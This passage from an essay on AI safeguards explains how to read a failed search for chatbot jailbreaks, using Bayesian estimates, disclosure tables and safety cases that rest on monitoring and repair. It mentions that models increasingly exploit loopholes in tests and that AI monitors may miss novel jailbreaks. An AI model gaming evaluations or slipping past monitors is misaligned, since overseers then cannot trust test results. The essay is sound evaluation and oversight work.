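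Assume that each chatbot had a 90 per cent chance of containing a universal jailbreak before the test, and that, if there is one, novices would find it on average once in 2,000 hours and experts with full access once in 500. Novices testing for 50 hours would then have a 1 − e^(−50/2,000), or 2.5 per cent, chance of finding an existing jailbreak. Experts testing for 3,000 hours would have a 1 − e^(−3,000/500), or 99.8 per cent, chance. If neither test finds one, then by Bayes' rule the chance that a universal jailbreak exists is still 90 per cent for the first chatbot but only about 2 per cent for the second.

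The 2 per cent figure is too low, because the calculation assumes that the experts would eventually find any jailbreak if they kept going. Suppose instead that one jailbreak in five depends on an idea that none of them will have. Their chance of finding a jailbreak if one exists then falls to 80 per cent, and the chance that one exists despite their null result rises to about 65 per cent. Another 3,000 hours from the same people would hardly change this. On these assumptions, a universal jailbreak is more likely than not even after the second company's null result, which is about as good as any that AI developers have published.

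The two tests differ more in the lower bounds they set on the average effort needed to break the system. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, the novices' failure rules out an average below about 17 hours of novice work. The experts' failure rules out an average below about 1,000 hours of expert work, or $125,000 at the rate Schneier used, for the kinds of attack they know how to look for. FAR.AI's dollar figures are lower bounds of this sort.

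A reader can do these sums only if the companies publish the facts behind them. Each company might report something like this:

| What to publish | First company | Second company |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | 25 volunteers with no experience | 12 specialists, with their past results |
| Active hours | 50 | 3,000 |
| Access | Public website | Design, parameters and filter scores |
| Planted flaws found | Not tested | 16 of 20 |
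| Payment | A prize for a complete break | Hourly pay and a bonus for breaks |
| Closest attempt | Not recorded | Answers to 4 of 8 questions |
| Harmless requests refused | 12% | 0.3% |
| Version and dates | Prototype, last year | Current version, last month |

Finding 16 of the 20 planted flaws suggests a detection probability of 80 per cent, but the true value could plausibly lie between 56 and 94 per cent. The chance that a jailbreak remains could then be from 34 to 80 per cent, even if planted flaws are as hard to find as natural ones.

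The number of participants means little by itself. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak et al., 2025) describes an exercise open to any adult living in the United States. The exercise enrolled 457 people, who tried, for example, to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food. The organisers chose a red team from the 30 highest scorers for a later exercise at a security conference. A sponsor who did this could publish the qualifying scores as evidence of the team's skill. The open round is also useful because people from many backgrounds may think of attacks that specialists would not.

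Companies should also publish the rules, the exact definition of a win, and anything they excluded. Ideally they would register each contest publicly before it starts, as medical researchers register clinical trials, so that they could not announce only the contests nobody won.

### A null result as one premise among several

A company might want to argue that its chatbot is unlikely to help an amateur make a biological weapon. A capable red team's failure to break the safeguards supports this argument, but the company also needs evidence of how likely the team was to succeed if a break existed. The company also has to address any breaks the team missed, and can argue that it would detect someone using one through monitoring and could fix the problem before anyone came to serious harm.

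In the same example, suppose the chance of a remaining jailbreak is 65 per cent and a malicious user has an even chance of finding it within a year. Suppose also that monitoring catches 90 per cent of such users and the company acts in time for 90 per cent of those it catches, so it fails to stop 19 per cent overall. The chance of an unstopped misuse in the year is then 0.65 × 0.5 × 0.19, or about 6 per cent. Without the experts' null result, it would have been about 9 per cent. Months of expert work have reduced the risk by less than a third, and most of the protection comes from monitoring and repair.

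This calculation also treats the premises as independent, which probably understates the risk. The jailbreaks that survive expert testing are the ones the experts did not think of, and monitors that the same company trains on known attacks may miss them too. If monitoring caught only 40 per cent of these jailbreaks, the risk would rise to about 21 per cent.

Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2025) work through an argument of this kind in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A hypothetical developer asks a red team to measure how much effort it takes to get past a chatbot's safeguards. The developer then uses this measurement in a mathematical model of how many people would try to misuse the chatbot and how many would give up when faced with that much effort, to estimate how far the safeguards reduce the expected harm. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release,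 so that if the safeguards become easier to break, it can respond before the risk grows too large.

This approach makes good use of a null result because it needs an estimate of the effort required to find a jailbreak, not a claim that none exists. If a red team spends 3,000 hours without success, the developer can enter a lower bound on that effort into the model and check whether the risk is acceptable even at that bound. The approach also makes narrow jailbreaks easier to deal with. During the dispute over Fable 5, for example, an agreed model of this type could have shown whether Amazon's finding changed the expected harm. The model's other inputs are its weak point because nobody has good data on how many people would try to make a biological weapon or how easily they would give up.

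AISI's 2025 guidance on evaluating safeguards sets out a similar order of work. A developer should first state what the safeguards have to achieve, then describe them, gather evidence that they are good enough, and plan how to reassess them after release. Finally, the developer should explain why the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. Stating the requirement first matters because a developer who writes it after the tests can choose one the safeguards have already met.

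The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* shows where such arguments are weakest. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, partly because models increasingly exploit loopholes in the tests. This lowers the probability of detection by an unknown amount. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Those companies were right not to treat a lack of proof of danger as proof of safety. But most such risk management, they add, remains voluntary.

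The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a list of research priorities by more than 100 contributors, says that developers are distributing models with dangerous biological and chemical abilities behind safeguards that people can consistently get round. It adds that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which makes the oversight harder for people to verify. A safety case that relies on an AI monitor therefore needs separate evidence about the monitor.

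A safety case for an open-weight model, which people run on their own computers, mostly cannot rely on monitoring or repair. The *Singapore Consensus* puts these models only 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones, and notes that their safeguards are relatively easy to remove. The safety case therefore has to show that the model lacks the dangerous ability, for instance because the developer filtered the relevant material out of its training data. The red team should then try to train the ability back in, since a real attacker could do the same. The consensus also calls for more work on preparing society for failures, because attempts to prevent harm have not been enough.

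### The objection that it all rests on judgement

Critics can fairly say that these arguments present guesses as calculations. The figures for detection probability, monitoring and repair come from opinion, usually that of people who want to release the product. A developer who dislikes the answer can adjust an input until the risk looks acceptable.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because Nimrods had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the work as a paperwork exercise, in effect accepting a long null result in place of an investigation, and missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

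A company relies on judgement whether or not it writes that judgement down. If it releases a chatbot because nobody won the bounty, it has made assumptions about how good the search was and what would happen after a break, but nobody else can examine them. If a company states in a written safety case that monitoring catches 90 per cent of misuse, a critic can ask for the evidence. Herley and van Oorschot see the same advantage in a proof.

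Companies can also test some of the judgements. They can plant flaws to see how many the red team finds, and have people use a secret jailbreak on the live system to see whether the monitors detect it and how long a fix takes. If a company has estimated for many contests that each had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a flaw, outsiders can check how often later attackers found flaws that those contests had missed.

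This reply works only if somebody other than the developer can reject the case. Writing down the Nimrod's safety case did not help, because the people who should have challenged it shared its authors' confidence. An outside reviewer needs access to the evidence and enough time to run some of their own attacks. The developer should also commit in advance to what would make it withdraw the case. For example, it might promise to restrict the chatbot if anyone breaks the safeguards for less than $50,000, or if a fix takes longer than a week. A regulator could then hold the developer to that promise without agreeing with every number in the argument.
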